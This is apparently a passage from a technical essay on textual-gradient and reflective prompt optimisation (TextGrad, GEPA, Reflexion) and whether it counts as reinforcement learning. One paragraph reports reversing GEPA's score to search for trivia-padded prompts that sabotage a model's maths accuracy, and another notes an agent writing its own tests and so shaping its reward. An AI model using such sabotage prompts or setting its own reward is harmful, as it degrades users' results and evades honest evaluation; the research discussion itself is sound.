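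TextGrad represents a system as a computation graph. Each node is a piece of text, such as a prompt, a question or an answer, and an arrow runs from each input to the output that a model produces from it. Suppose the software company now uses two model calls. The first condenses each message to one line, and the second classifies that line. A customer writes a friendly greeting, then "I have now waited nine days for a reply about my order." The first call outputs "Customer asks about an order", and the second outputs No.

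The backward pass starts at the end of the graph:

1. An evaluator compares the answer with the label and writes that it should have been Yes, because the customer is complaining about a delay.
2. A model reads the condensed line, the classifier's answer and the criticism of that answer. It writes that the line should have mentioned the nine-day wait.
3. A model reads the first prompt, the condensed line and the criticism of that line. It writes that the prompt should tell the model to keep any delay or fault that the customer mentions.
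4. A model rewrites the first prompt to take account of this criticism.

The classifier handled the line it received correctly here. If its prompt were the only one that could change, it might end up treating every question about an order as a complaint.

In general, a node $v$ gets one criticism for each later node $w$ that uses it:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w \in \text{Successors}(v)} \nabla_f\left(v, w, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right)$$

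Each fraction stands for a piece of text, though it is written like a derivative. $\mathcal{L}$ is the final evaluation, $\nabla_f$ is a model call that writes criticism, and the union sign collects the criticisms. A backward pass needs at most one extra model call per arrow. The critic's instructions are generic. *STEVE* (2026), which tries to make this kind of optimisation more stable, reproduces a version that ends "Be very creative, critical, and intelligent."

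Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used TextGrad to revise individual answers instead of prompts, a use closer to Self-Refine. On a set of hard programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% on the first try, 31% with Reflexion and 36% with TextGrad.

In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o wrote the criticism and GPT-3.5 did the tasks. Each run used 12 batches of three examples. After each batch, the new prompt replaced the old one only if it scored better on a validation set of labelled examples that the critic didn't see. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words, and from 72.9% to 81.1% on school maths problems. A rival method that adds worked examples to the prompt matched the final scores on word sorting and maths, but reached 84.9% on counting. The final maths prompt is mostly general advice, such as restating the problem and checking each step, which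 a teacher might have suggested without this method.

### How far the gradient analogy goes

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call gradients a metaphor for textual feedback. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) is more literal, describing the textual gradient as prescribing "a precise revision vector". But there is no vector, and some terms in the comparison match their mathematical counterparts more closely than others.

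| Term | In weight training | In textual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A number computed by a differentiable function | A list of errors, a test result or a written evaluation |
| Gradient | The direction in which the loss rises fastest, with a size for every weight | A model's written opinion of what is wrong |
| Chain rule | Multiplication of derivatives | A model call that turns criticism of an output into criticism of an input |
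| Sum over examples | Addition, in which opposite effects cancel | Criticisms joined into one text, which a model has to reconcile |
| Step size | A number chosen in advance | No numerical counterpart, since the editing model decides how much to change |
| Momentum | A running average of past gradients | Earlier versions of the text, shown to the editing model |

With numerical gradients, the chain rule is exact however many steps the chain has. If a tiny increase in $v$ raises $w$ by three times as much, and a tiny increase in $w$ raises the loss by twice as much, then a tiny increase in $v$ raises the loss by six times as much. In the textual version, one model call produces a guess about how the condensed line affected the classifier, another call builds on that guess, and either call can introduce an error.

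Unlike numerical weight updates, conflicting critiques don't cancel out when combined. If one example raises a weight by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the weight stays where it is. But if the editing model gets one critique in favor of a stricter definition of a complaint and another in favor of a looser one, it might find a rule that satisfies both, which is a better result than adding numbers could give, or it might just follow the last one.

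Pryzant and colleagues call their step size "adaptive", meaning that the model decides how large an edit to make. The model could be asked for small edits, but changing a single word such as "not" can reverse what a prompt does. In weight training, a small enough step against a nonzero gradient lowers the loss on the examples used to compute that gradient. Text edits have no such guarantee, which is probably the most important gap in the analogy. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that these methods often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy doesn't accurately explain how they behave.

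Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems*, tried to correct an omission in TextGrad. In real differentiation, the effect of one input on an output depends on the current values of the other inputs. TextGrad's formula leaves those values out, so the critic of an instruction gets the instruction and the answer, but not explicitly the question. Wang and colleagues worry that the rewritten instruction could then simply contain the last correct answer. Their method, semantic backpropagation, gives the critic all the inputs to the node.

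It scored 93.2% on school maths problems, compared with 78.2% for TextGrad, although the two were about equal on a programming benchmark (27.8% and 27.6%). Wang and colleagues had modified TextGrad's code to remove assumptions about the task, so some of the gap may come from the set-up. They also took their own method apart on the political statements, with five runs for most versions:

| Version | Accuracy | Standard error |
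|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| No written feedback | 66.0% | 2.8 |
| Feedback without the other inputs | 63.2% | 4.1 |
| No validation check before an update | 49.2% | 5.0 |

The standard errors are large, and only the last drop is clearly larger than the noise. Without the check, the system did about as well as random guessing on a yes-or-no task. Leaving out the other inputs lowered the score by 8 points, which fits Wang and colleagues' diagnosis but could easily be chance. They conclude that the check is essential because no theory guarantees that a textual update will help.

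Another option is to check the criticism itself. In *TextualVerifier*, Situmorang, Krisnadhi and Wibisono (2025) had a model break TextGrad's evaluations into steps, write alternative versions of each step and take a majority vote. Accuracy on 412 exam questions rose from 68.2% to 70.4%, or about nine questions. When they applied the same procedure to the revised answers instead, accuracy fell to 65.0%, so the extra model calls don't reliably catch mistakes and can introduce new ones.

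### How GEPA evolves a set of prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) dropped most of the gradient vocabulary in *GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto) and described prompt rewriting as evolution. Like TextGrad, GEPA works on systems with several model calls. It treats each call as a module with its own prompt. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for the system.

GEPA divides its labelled examples into a feedback set, which supplies material for criticism, and a validation set, which it uses only for scores. It begins by scoring the original system on the whole validation set. Then it repeats the following steps until it has used up its budget of attempts:

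1. Choose a parent from the pool of candidates.
2. Choose one module of the parent, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the parent on three examples from the feedback set, and record the full trace: what each module received, how it reasoned and what it produced. A feedback function returns a score for each attempt and any text that the evaluation generated, such as a compiler error.
4. Show a model the module's current prompt together with the traces, scores and feedback, and have it write a new prompt for that module.
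5. Run the resulting child on the same three examples. If its score isn't higher than the parent's, discard it.
6. If the score is higher, run the child on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

In the HotpotQA experiments, the feedback listed the relevant documents that the system had failed to find at each stage. The instructions for rewriting also call for any specialised facts about the task, since the system may not have access to them later. One prompt, for a module that writes a follow-up search query, grew from a single line to about a page. The final version explains that the missing documents often cover a broader subject that the first results only mention. Its example is a question about the population of a whole region when the first document covers just one parish.

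The "Pareto" part is how GEPA chooses a parent. Suppose the pool has three candidates, and the validation set has five tasks that each candidate either passes or fails:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 40% |
| X | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 80% |
| Y | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | 20% |

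A greedy method would always rewrite X. A beam search that keeps two candidates would keep X and the original and discard Y, the only candidate that can do task 5. GEPA looks for the best candidates on each task separately. It drops the original because X does at least as well on every task and better on some. That leaves X, which is best on four tasks, and Y, which is best on one. GEPA then picks a parent at random in proportion to these counts, as *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes, so X has a probability of 4/5 and Y has 1/5. Rewrites of Y can then keep whatever in its prompt solves task 5.

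GEPA can also merge two candidates. If one descendant of the original system has a better search prompt and another has a better answering prompt, GEPA can build a child with both. It does this only if the two have a common ancestor, neither scores worse than that ancestor, and at least one module has changed in one line of descent but not in the other. The child inherits existing prompts, so no model has to write new ones. With GPT-4.1 Mini, up to five merges per run raised the average score on six benchmarks from 65.2 to 66.4. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, merging lowered the average from 54.9 to 52.4, and Agrawal and colleagues think the merges may have come at the wrong time.

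### Where scores still decide

Language feedback in GEPA affects which prompts the model proposes, but GEPA selects among them using only numerical scores. A child prompt gets a full test if it scores well enough on three examples. Scores on individual validation tasks then determine which candidates can become parents, and the user gets the candidate with the highest average across those tasks.

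Agrawal and colleagues ran a comparison that shows how much this matters. They kept the rest of the system the same and changed only the rule for choosing a parent. These are the average scores for Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks:

| Rule for choosing a parent | Average score |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 48.8 |
| Always the best candidate so far | 54.9 |
| Beam search with four candidates | 54.0 |
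| GEPA's rule | 61.3 |

All three versions that rewrite prompts use written reflection, but GEPA's selection rule gains about twice as much as the others. About half of GEPA's improvement therefore comes from a better way of using scores, which is a bit surprising for a method promoted for its use of language. The language may still matter, since a selection rule needs good candidates to choose from. But we can't determine how much the written feedback contributes by comparing GEPA with a different optimiser. This applies to the headline comparison with GRPO and to the one with TextGrad, which scored 59.1 against GEPA's 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

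Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA also uses most of its attempts on validation, which only shows which candidate is better. On HotpotQA, the parent and child each attempt the same three examples first. If the child fails this test, only those six attempts are used. If it passes, it also attempts the 300 validation examples, bringing the total to 306.

Reversing the score makes the same loop search for prompts that worsen a model's performance without contradicting the task. One such search produced an instruction padded with trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins. It lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder for the final answer instead of an actual answer.

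*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) follows one successful run. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 500 maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a prompt improved by hand gained only 2 points, which could be chance. GEPA discarded two proposed prompts after little computation because they failed on the small batch. Another did better on some validation tasks but not on average, so GEPA kept it as a possible parent for later prompts but did not choose it as the final one. Another run might have turned out differently.

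### Changes to the algorithm in 2026

GEPA proposes one prompt at a time and waits for its results before proposing the next, so a run can take hours. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) instead works in batches, generating new prompts from several parents at once. A proposal can't use results from others in its batch, but according to the paper's title, batching produces better prompts as well as faster runs.

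*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) also expands several parents at once, and cuts the number of full validations from 30 to 20. It addresses another problem too, which is that the original loop wastes attempts when the parent answers all the sampled examples correctly, because there is nothing to fix. GRPO has the same problem, but GEPA can at least learn from a batch in which every attempt fails. The new variants did best in seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark, but this count compares several variants with GEPA, which gives them more chances to come out ahead.

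Other changes affect the evidence the critic receives. *HERO* (2026), a method for writing programs, gives the critic the previous round's edits to the prompt, programs that succeeded and failed under those edits, and the results of running them. The successful programs help the critic identify which parts of the prompt to leave alone, which ProTeGi's critic can't do because it receives only errors.

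For long chains of model calls, the backward pass itself seems to be the problem. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways it breaks down. The criticism can grow at every step until it no longer fits in the context. If a model summarises it to save space, the early modules can end up with only vague advice. The paper proposes optimising modules locally instead of sending criticism through the whole system. *TextResNet* (2026) tested artificial chains of 5 to 20 steps built from HotpotQA. TextGrad's performance fell rapidly as the chains got longer, and adding summaries made it worse in the long ones. A redesigned backward pass held up at 20 steps. Real gradients can also explode or vanish in deep networks, so the analogy helped researchers identify a real problem here.

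### One prompt for all tasks, and the data it needs

An optimised prompt is much easier to use than notes on individual tasks. The agent doesn't need to fail first, retrieve anything or write reflections while a customer waits. People can read the prompt and test it on cases they care about before deploying it. It may also work with another model. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

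The drawback is that one prompt has to serve every task. An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues on writing low-level code for a type of AMD chip shows roughly how much performance is lost. With GPT-4o and ten rounds of ordinary refinement, the agent's code reached 4.3% of the chip's vector capacity on average. Taking GEPA's best result for each program raised this to 30.5%, and the best single prompt gave 26.9%. A single prompt therefore kept most of the gain, although GEPA had developed that prompt on the same programs.

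A single prompt can also make a model's behaviour more uniform. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) optimised a prompt for playing noughts and crosses with Qwen3 8B. In 200 games against a simple opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6, while playing strength improved modestly. This loss of variety is harmless in noughts and crosses, but it would be a problem for a system meant to produce varied ideas.

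The larger drawback is the need for data. Reflexion needs one task that the agent can repeat and some way to tell whether it has succeeded. GEPA's experiments used 45 to about 150 training examples for most benchmarks, and up to 300 more for validation, all with answers or some other means of scoring. That is little compared with weight training, but a person with one unusual problem to solve doesn't have that many examples. The examples also have to resemble future tasks, and if those tasks change, the prompt doesn't adapt unless someone runs the optimiser again.

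The validation set has to be large because the highest-scoring of many candidates may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose an optimiser produces 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 50 examples. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 50}$, or about 6.5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would be about 82% on average, so the optimiser would report a false improvement of 12 points. With 300 examples, the false improvement would still be about 5 points. In practice, all the candidates are scored on the same examples, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. But the selected prompt's validation score is still too high on average, and an unbiased estimate needs a third set of examples that wasn't used for criticism or selection.

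## The case that this is reinforcement learning

These methods can count as reinforcement learning even though the model's weights don't change, because Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the subject by a problem. An agent acts in an environment and has to find out which actions bring the most reward. Nobody tells it the right action, so it has to try things, and the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Any method "well suited to solving that problem" counts as reinforcement learning.

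Their first worked example uses no neural network. A program plays noughts and crosses and keeps a table of its current estimate of the chance of winning from each position. Won positions get a 1, lost and drawn ones get a 0, and the rest start at 0.5. The program looks up the positions it could move to, usually picks the one with the highest estimate, and learns only by correcting the table as it plays.

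Evolutionary methods don't need the table. They generate complete policies, score each one over some number of games, and keep and vary the best. Sutton and Barto accept that this can solve reinforcement learning problems, but they don't call it reinforcement learning, because such methods ignore which positions came up in a game and which moves the policy chose. By that usage, a search that paraphrases prompts and keeps the top scorers isn't reinforcement learning either. GEPA fits the term better, despite its evolutionary vocabulary, because a model reads the full trace of each attempt before it rewrites a prompt.

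### Memory as the adjustable part of the policy

If a table can be the part that learns, a page of notes can be too. Let $m$ be the text that an agent keeps between attempts, and hold the weights $\theta$ constant:

$$J(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot,\, m)}\big[R(\tau)\big], \qquad m' = \mathcal{U}(m, \tau, f)$$

$J(m)$ is the average return of the frozen model with $m$ in its context, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the memory update from Du's loop, here with feedback $f$. If a note raises the success rate in the median task from 0.25 to 0.9, $J$ rises by the same amount, so the agent's own experience has increased its expected return. For a prompt optimiser, $m$ is the prompt, and $J$ also averages over tasks.

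Shinn and colleagues set up Reflexion in these terms. They define the policy as the agent's memory together with the choice of model, which gives the following correspondence:

| | Weight training | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights $\theta$ | The last one to three notes |
| Experience | Many attempts | One failed attempt at a time |
| Reward | A number for each attempt | The Evaluator's score |
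| Update rule | A step along the gradient | A model writes a note, which replaces the oldest one if the memory is full |

Sutton and Barto consider trial and error and delayed reward the most distinctive features of reinforcement learning, and the household tasks in ALFWorld have both. An agent can take 30 actions before it finds out that it has failed. It then has to work out which action caused the failure, a task researchers call the credit assignment problem. Shinn and colleagues present the reflection as a way to solve this problem, because the model can infer that one early action led to two later mistakes and write down what it should have done instead.

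A note does nothing without a model that can read it, but a table of values also needs a program to look the values up. The language model contributes more than that program does. The noughts-and-crosses program starts with almost no information about good play, while a language model has already learned concepts such as the median before it reads the note.

### Networks trained to learn from their context

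Researchers have also built networks specifically to do reinforcement learning with fixed weights. The approach goes back to at least 2016, but Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, gave it its current name. They note that an agent's actions are a function of its history of observations, actions and rewards. They call a policy an algorithm if it conditions on a history long enough to show learning, such as one covering several episodes. Such an algorithm can improve without weight changes because its history grows.

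Their method, algorithm distillation, works like this:

1. Train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on each of many tasks, and save everything it does, from its first clumsy attempts onwards.
2. Train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each action in these records from the history before it.
3. Freeze the transformer, and let it act in a new task with an empty context that fills up with its own actions and rewards.

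The training in step 2 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $n$ counts the tasks, $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step, $o_t$ is the current observation and $a_t$ is the action the original agent took. The original agents get better over the course of each record. To predict their actions well, the network has to predict the improvement too.

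In one test environment, the agent walks around a dark room of 9 by 9 squares, and only a reward reveals the goal. Another test used ten slot machines. The good machines were odd-numbered 95% of the time during training, but even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. The frozen network still learned which machines to play, so it can't have memorised the answer. A network trained only on expert play, with no record of learning, did poorly.

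This is good evidence that fixed weights and reinforcement learning are compatible. But Laskin and colleagues trained their network on exactly this kind of record, in small artificial worlds, so it doesn't follow that a general language model can do the same.

### Rewards in a language model's context

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that it can. They use direct in-context reinforcement learning, in which a frozen model sees its own earlier attempts and their rewards, with no summary or critique. Each round has three steps:

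1. The prompt contains all earlier attempts with their rewards, as far as they fit, followed by the task and an instruction.
2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. A reward function scores the attempt, and the software stores both for the next round.

The numbers are labeled "Reward", with no other explanation. The instruction can be to explore, by writing something completely different from every earlier attempt, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to get a higher reward. The "preset" version of the method alternates between the two, and the "autonomous" version lets the model choose.

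In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers into 24 with basic arithmetic. One published attempt starts with 4, 9, 10 and 13. It adds 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracts 13 to get 6, then adds 4 to get 10. The rewards for the three steps are 3, 3 and 0. The zero identifies the last step as the mistake, since multiplying 6 by 4 would have solved the problem. This feedback is purely numerical, but it is much more informative than a pass or fail.

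The rewards in this game came from GPT-4.1, which also played it, on a scale of 0, 1 and 3 for how likely each step was to lead to 24. The experiment used 100 problems and 50 rounds. ScienceWorld has 30 simulated science tasks, such as boiling water, and supplies its own rewards, up to 100 per task. There the model was the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives the best result that each method reached over its rounds:

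| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, average return |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 49% | 75 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Attempts and rewards, preset | 90% | 88 |
| Attempts and rewards, autonomous | 84% | 87 |

The lead in the Game of 24 is very large, but the baselines are weak. A single answer with a long chain of reasoning solved 47% of the problems, as many as Self-Refine solved in 50 rounds. On ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues report a lead of about 20% over the baselines, but in the best returns above, the lead over Self-Refine is only 5 points.

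They also asked GPT-4.1 to write four-paragraph stories, with each paragraph ending in a prescribed sentence, and used its own coherence scores from 1 to 10 as rewards. In comparisons adjusted for length, an automated judge preferred the stories from direct in-context reinforcement learning 59.5% of the time against Reflexion, 86.3% against Self-Refine and 93.8% against the best of 50 independent attempts. Over another 50 rounds, Self-Refine levelled off and then got worse, while the new method kept improving.

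The results on competition maths were more mixed. With Song and colleagues' method, the open model Qwen3-32B went from 9.1% to 33.3% on problems from HMMT, a tournament for school students, compared with 23.3% for Reflexion. With the model's reasoning mode switched on, Self-Refine was one problem ahead of their method on AIME, 83.3% against 80.0%, so their claim that it outperforms the others in all settings isn't quite right.

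In their most interesting experiment, they tried to separate learning from search. They gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended, and had it guess the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the wording of the real abstract appears in the guess. The best of 1,024 independent guesses scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. Direct in-context reinforcement learning reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. The model couldn't have known these abstracts, so it presumably got the extra information from the rewards. However, recall doesn't penalise extra words, so longer guesses might explain some of the gain.

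### The duck test

Song and colleagues sum up their evidence as a "duck test": if a process looks, swims and quacks like reinforcement learning, it probably is. They report that the reward rises over the rounds and that the model trades off exploration against exploitation. Performance also falls when the context holds only the last three attempts, or when all the rewards are set to zero.

These signs are not equally convincing. We would also expect rising rewards and a benefit from more context if the model were only searching from its best attempts so far. In the preset version, the experimenters tell the model when to explore. That exploration also seems to have been unnecessary, because a version that always exploited did about as well. The autonomous version is a fairer test, since the model decides for itself.

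The best evidence is the drop in performance when zeros replaced the rewards, which suggests that the model uses the numbers. But a zero next to a good attempt is false information, which could itself do harm. A version that explored without seeing any rewards avoided this problem and also did significantly worse, though it lacked the instruction to build on earlier attempts. Other researchers reversed the rewards and got contrary results.

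Song and colleagues also examined Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. They randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10 to earlier stories. In 597 of 2,048 heads (29%), attention to a story correlated with its reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This shows that the network responds to the numbers, but not that the response improves the next story. It would also be useful to know how many heads respond to a 1 or a 10 when the number has a meaningless label instead of being called a reward.

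### Why Song and colleagues exclude critiques

All of this is evidence for reinforcement learning from numerical feedback. Song and colleagues deliberately left textual gradients out of their method and don't extend their claim to verbal feedback. They write that Self-Refine, Reflexion and textual gradients resemble language-guided search, because each critique acts as a new instruction for the next revision. With only numbers, the model has to infer what a better answer would look like.

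Song and colleagues distinguish their results from verbal reinforcement, which makes those results awkward to cite in its support, but the distinction is debatable. In Reflexion, the same kind of frozen model also usually starts from a score, then writes down what it thinks went wrong. If that inference counts as reinforcement learning when it happens inside the network, it's hard to see why writing it out as a note should disqualify it. Under the textbook definition, it is enough that the agent as a whole gets a reward and improves. Song and colleagues make the stronger claim that the network itself carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm, and Reflexion gives no evidence for that.

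They also describe their comparison with Self-Refine and Reflexion as one between scalar and verbal feedback, but the methods differed in other ways. On ScienceWorld, the Reflexion agent's memory held its reflections, while the direct method kept the complete attempts. The critics also had no expertise beyond the model's own. The results therefore don't show that scalar feedback works better than good criticism.

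### Feedback that never becomes a number

The textbook definition requires a numerical reward, but a person can comment on an agent's work without ever giving a score. One argument that such comments still fit the definition relies on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". If the hypothesis is right, every comment reflects a reward function, even if nobody writes it down.

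Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward function can represent it exactly if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. "I can't compare them" is not allowed.
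- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B doesn't change when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

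The value $u$ of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step. Without the fifth condition there is still a reward function, but it may depend on the agent's entire history.

Ordinary feedback can break these rules. A reviewer may find one version of a program clearer and another faster, and be unable to rank them, which violates completeness. A manager may insist that the agent never risk deleting customer data, however much time it would save. This violates continuity, which implies that some tiny risk of deletion is worth taking for a faster result. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the reward hypothesis excludes goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments, no reward that depends only on the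 agent's latest step captures the chosen task.

Where the hypothesis holds, a suitable reward exists for the goal, but the agent doesn't necessarily receive it. The Alignment Forum post *reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* uses "reinforcement learning" more broadly than most people do, but still makes it a key assumption that the algorithm receives numerical rewards. By that standard, Reflexion and GEPA qualify because both use scores, while a chatbot that stores a user's request to be more polite doesn't.

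Corrections also complicate the case, because a reinforcement learner has to discover good actions itself. Sutton and Barto classify learning from examples supplied by a knowledgeable supervisor as supervised learning. The bank experiment included both success-or-failure feedback and corrections. An agent told only whether it succeeded is doing reinforcement learning, but one given the correct sequence of actions after a failure is doing something closer to supervised learning, even though it stores the lesson in the same memory. The case is therefore strongest for critiques that an agent derives from its own scores and weakest for expert advice, which is often the most useful kind of feedback.

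Sutton and Barto add that the agent must not be able to alter the reward function. Reflexion's programming agent writes its own tests, so it partly determines its own reward. One can treat those tests as an estimate of the real reward, which comes from the benchmark's hidden tests. The agent then learns from a signal that may be wrong.

### An update rule without a guarantee

A small enough gradient step in weight training is guaranteed not to lower the objective. Memory updates, like textual gradients, lack this guarantee, so $J(m')$ could be lower than $J(m)$. Shinn and colleagues call their reflection a "semantic" gradient signal, but they list the lack of a formal guarantee among the method's disadvantages. Three years later, Tayal and colleagues still count this lack among the field's open problems. Among other things, they suggest treating the critic as a source with a limited error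 rate and working out how many critiques an agent would then need.

These methods can count as reinforcement learning without a guarantee that each update will improve the agent. The textbook definition doesn't require one, and weight updates can also make a model worse, because in practice researchers only estimate the gradient. The lack of a guarantee does matter to anyone who uses these methods. GEPA and METAREFLECTION address it by testing each new text, but Reflexion stores its notes untested.

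### What the wider use of the term costs

Tayal and colleagues use "verbal reinforcement learning" to cover much more than notes and prompts. They sort the field by when language is used. Language can define the task, as in "You are in a room with two doors". It can also guide a model's reasoning while the weights stay fixed. Finally, it can be used to train the weights, for example when a judgement that one answer is better than another becomes training data. Their example is a coding agent that reads a bug description, revises its patch after error messages, and later has its weights trained on the attempts.

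This is a reasonable way to show how the techniques fit together in one product, but it is too broad as a definition. It counts task descriptions, which are not feedback on anything the agent has done, so almost any prompt would involve reinforcement learning. It also includes most training on human preferences, which reduces each judgement to a comparison or a number before the model learns from it. Notes that carry over between attempts become one subtype among many in a category that the survey describes mainly as improving a single episode.

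The breadth also combines different kinds of evidence. Tayal and colleagues cite Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval as an early result for verbal feedback, alongside InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-weight model that, after training on human preferences, outperformed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. Reflexion's agent kept its weights fixed, but InstructGPT improved because training changed its weights, so its result is no evidence that stored text can improve a frozen model.

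## The case that this is in-context learning or guided search

An agent that keeps retrying until a grader says "correct" will solve more tasks even if it learns nothing. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, chance of solving it within five attempts. An agent that writes a note after each failure would reach the same rate if all its notes were blank. A rising share of solved tasks is therefore evidence of learning only if it rises faster than it would with retries alone.

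The notes may still have an effect under either view. On the guided search view, they push the next attempt towards answers the model hasn't tried, and the grader identifies one that works. On the in-context learning view, relevant text in the context makes a good answer more likely, as examples in a prompt do, and the evaluation attached to that text adds little. Researchers can test how much the evaluation adds by making it false. If an agent improves because of the content of its feedback, false feedback should hurt its performance.

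### What retrying can explain

The formula usually overstates what retries achieve, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a 60% chance of success per attempt and the other half are impossible. The average is still 30%, but five attempts now solve only 49%. In an extreme case, the Game of 24 experiments by Song and colleagues, a single short answer from GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the problems. The formula predicts 95% after 50 attempts, but the actual figure was 49%, even with a perfect checker to select the best attempt.

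Retries also aren't independent if the failed attempts stay in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) cites an analysis of software-repair tasks in which assuming independence overestimated the rate of success within three attempts by 17.4 points.

The main reply to the retry objection comes from the baselines that Shinn and colleagues ran for Reflexion. On ALFWorld, the agent without notes stopped improving about halfway through, while the agent with notes kept solving new tasks. The plateau would make sense if the agent without notes had solved the easy tasks and had almost no chance at the rest without help. In that case, the notes must have raised the chance of success on the remaining tasks.

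The HotpotQA baseline is harder to interpret because it solved none of its failed questions on a retry. If 60 failed questions each had even a 5% chance of success on a retry, one round of retries would solve none of them only about 5% of the time. The model was probably repeating much the same answers, so almost any change to the context might have helped, even a note with no useful information.

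Comparing with varied attempts is fairer and gives a smaller gap. In the MemRL experiments, an agent using notes from the same task scored only about two points higher than ten independent attempts without memory.

Scoring each attempt separately, instead of counting the best one so far, also avoids the objection. Retries alone don't make the tenth attempt better on average than the first, so if average scores rise across attempts, something in the context must be responsible.

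### Flipping the rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, used this measure to study direct in-context reinforcement learning (raw past attempts with their scores). They had Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, work through 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The model made 10 attempts at each science task and 50 at each coding task. The experimenters varied the reward next to each stored attempt:

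- **True:** the actual score.
- **Flipped:** $r_{\max} - r + r_{\min}$, which gives the best attempt the worst score and vice versa.
- **Random:** a score drawn from those that occur in the benchmark.
- **None:** the attempt alone.

The model clearly beat a baseline that had no past attempts in its context, whether the rewards were true or flipped. Random or missing rewards worked about as well as true ones. Flipping the rewards lowered scores slightly on the coding tasks, but an agent that learned from its rewards should have got much worse.

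The statistics are less decisive than the curves. Kwon and colleagues compared true rewards with random and missing ones on each benchmark, and none of the six differences was significant. But on HumanEval+, the estimated advantage of true rewards over no rewards was 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to 13.0, which is wide enough to include Reflexion's 11-point gain on the original HumanEval. They also didn't report a significance test for flipped rewards, where a difference should be easiest to detect.

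In this experiment each run built its own memory, so the stored attempts differed as well as the rewards. To isolate the effect of the rewards, Kwon and colleagues gave six models a fixed memory of five attempts per problem and changed only the rewards. They used 30 problems from each coding benchmark, for a total of 360 problem-model pairs. A pair counted as improved if the model scored higher with true rewards than with no memory. It counted as reward-sensitive if true rewards also beat both random and flipped ones.

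| Model | Improved, out of 60 | Of these, reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 10 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 37 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 32 | 4 |
| **All six** | **147 of 360** | **14** |

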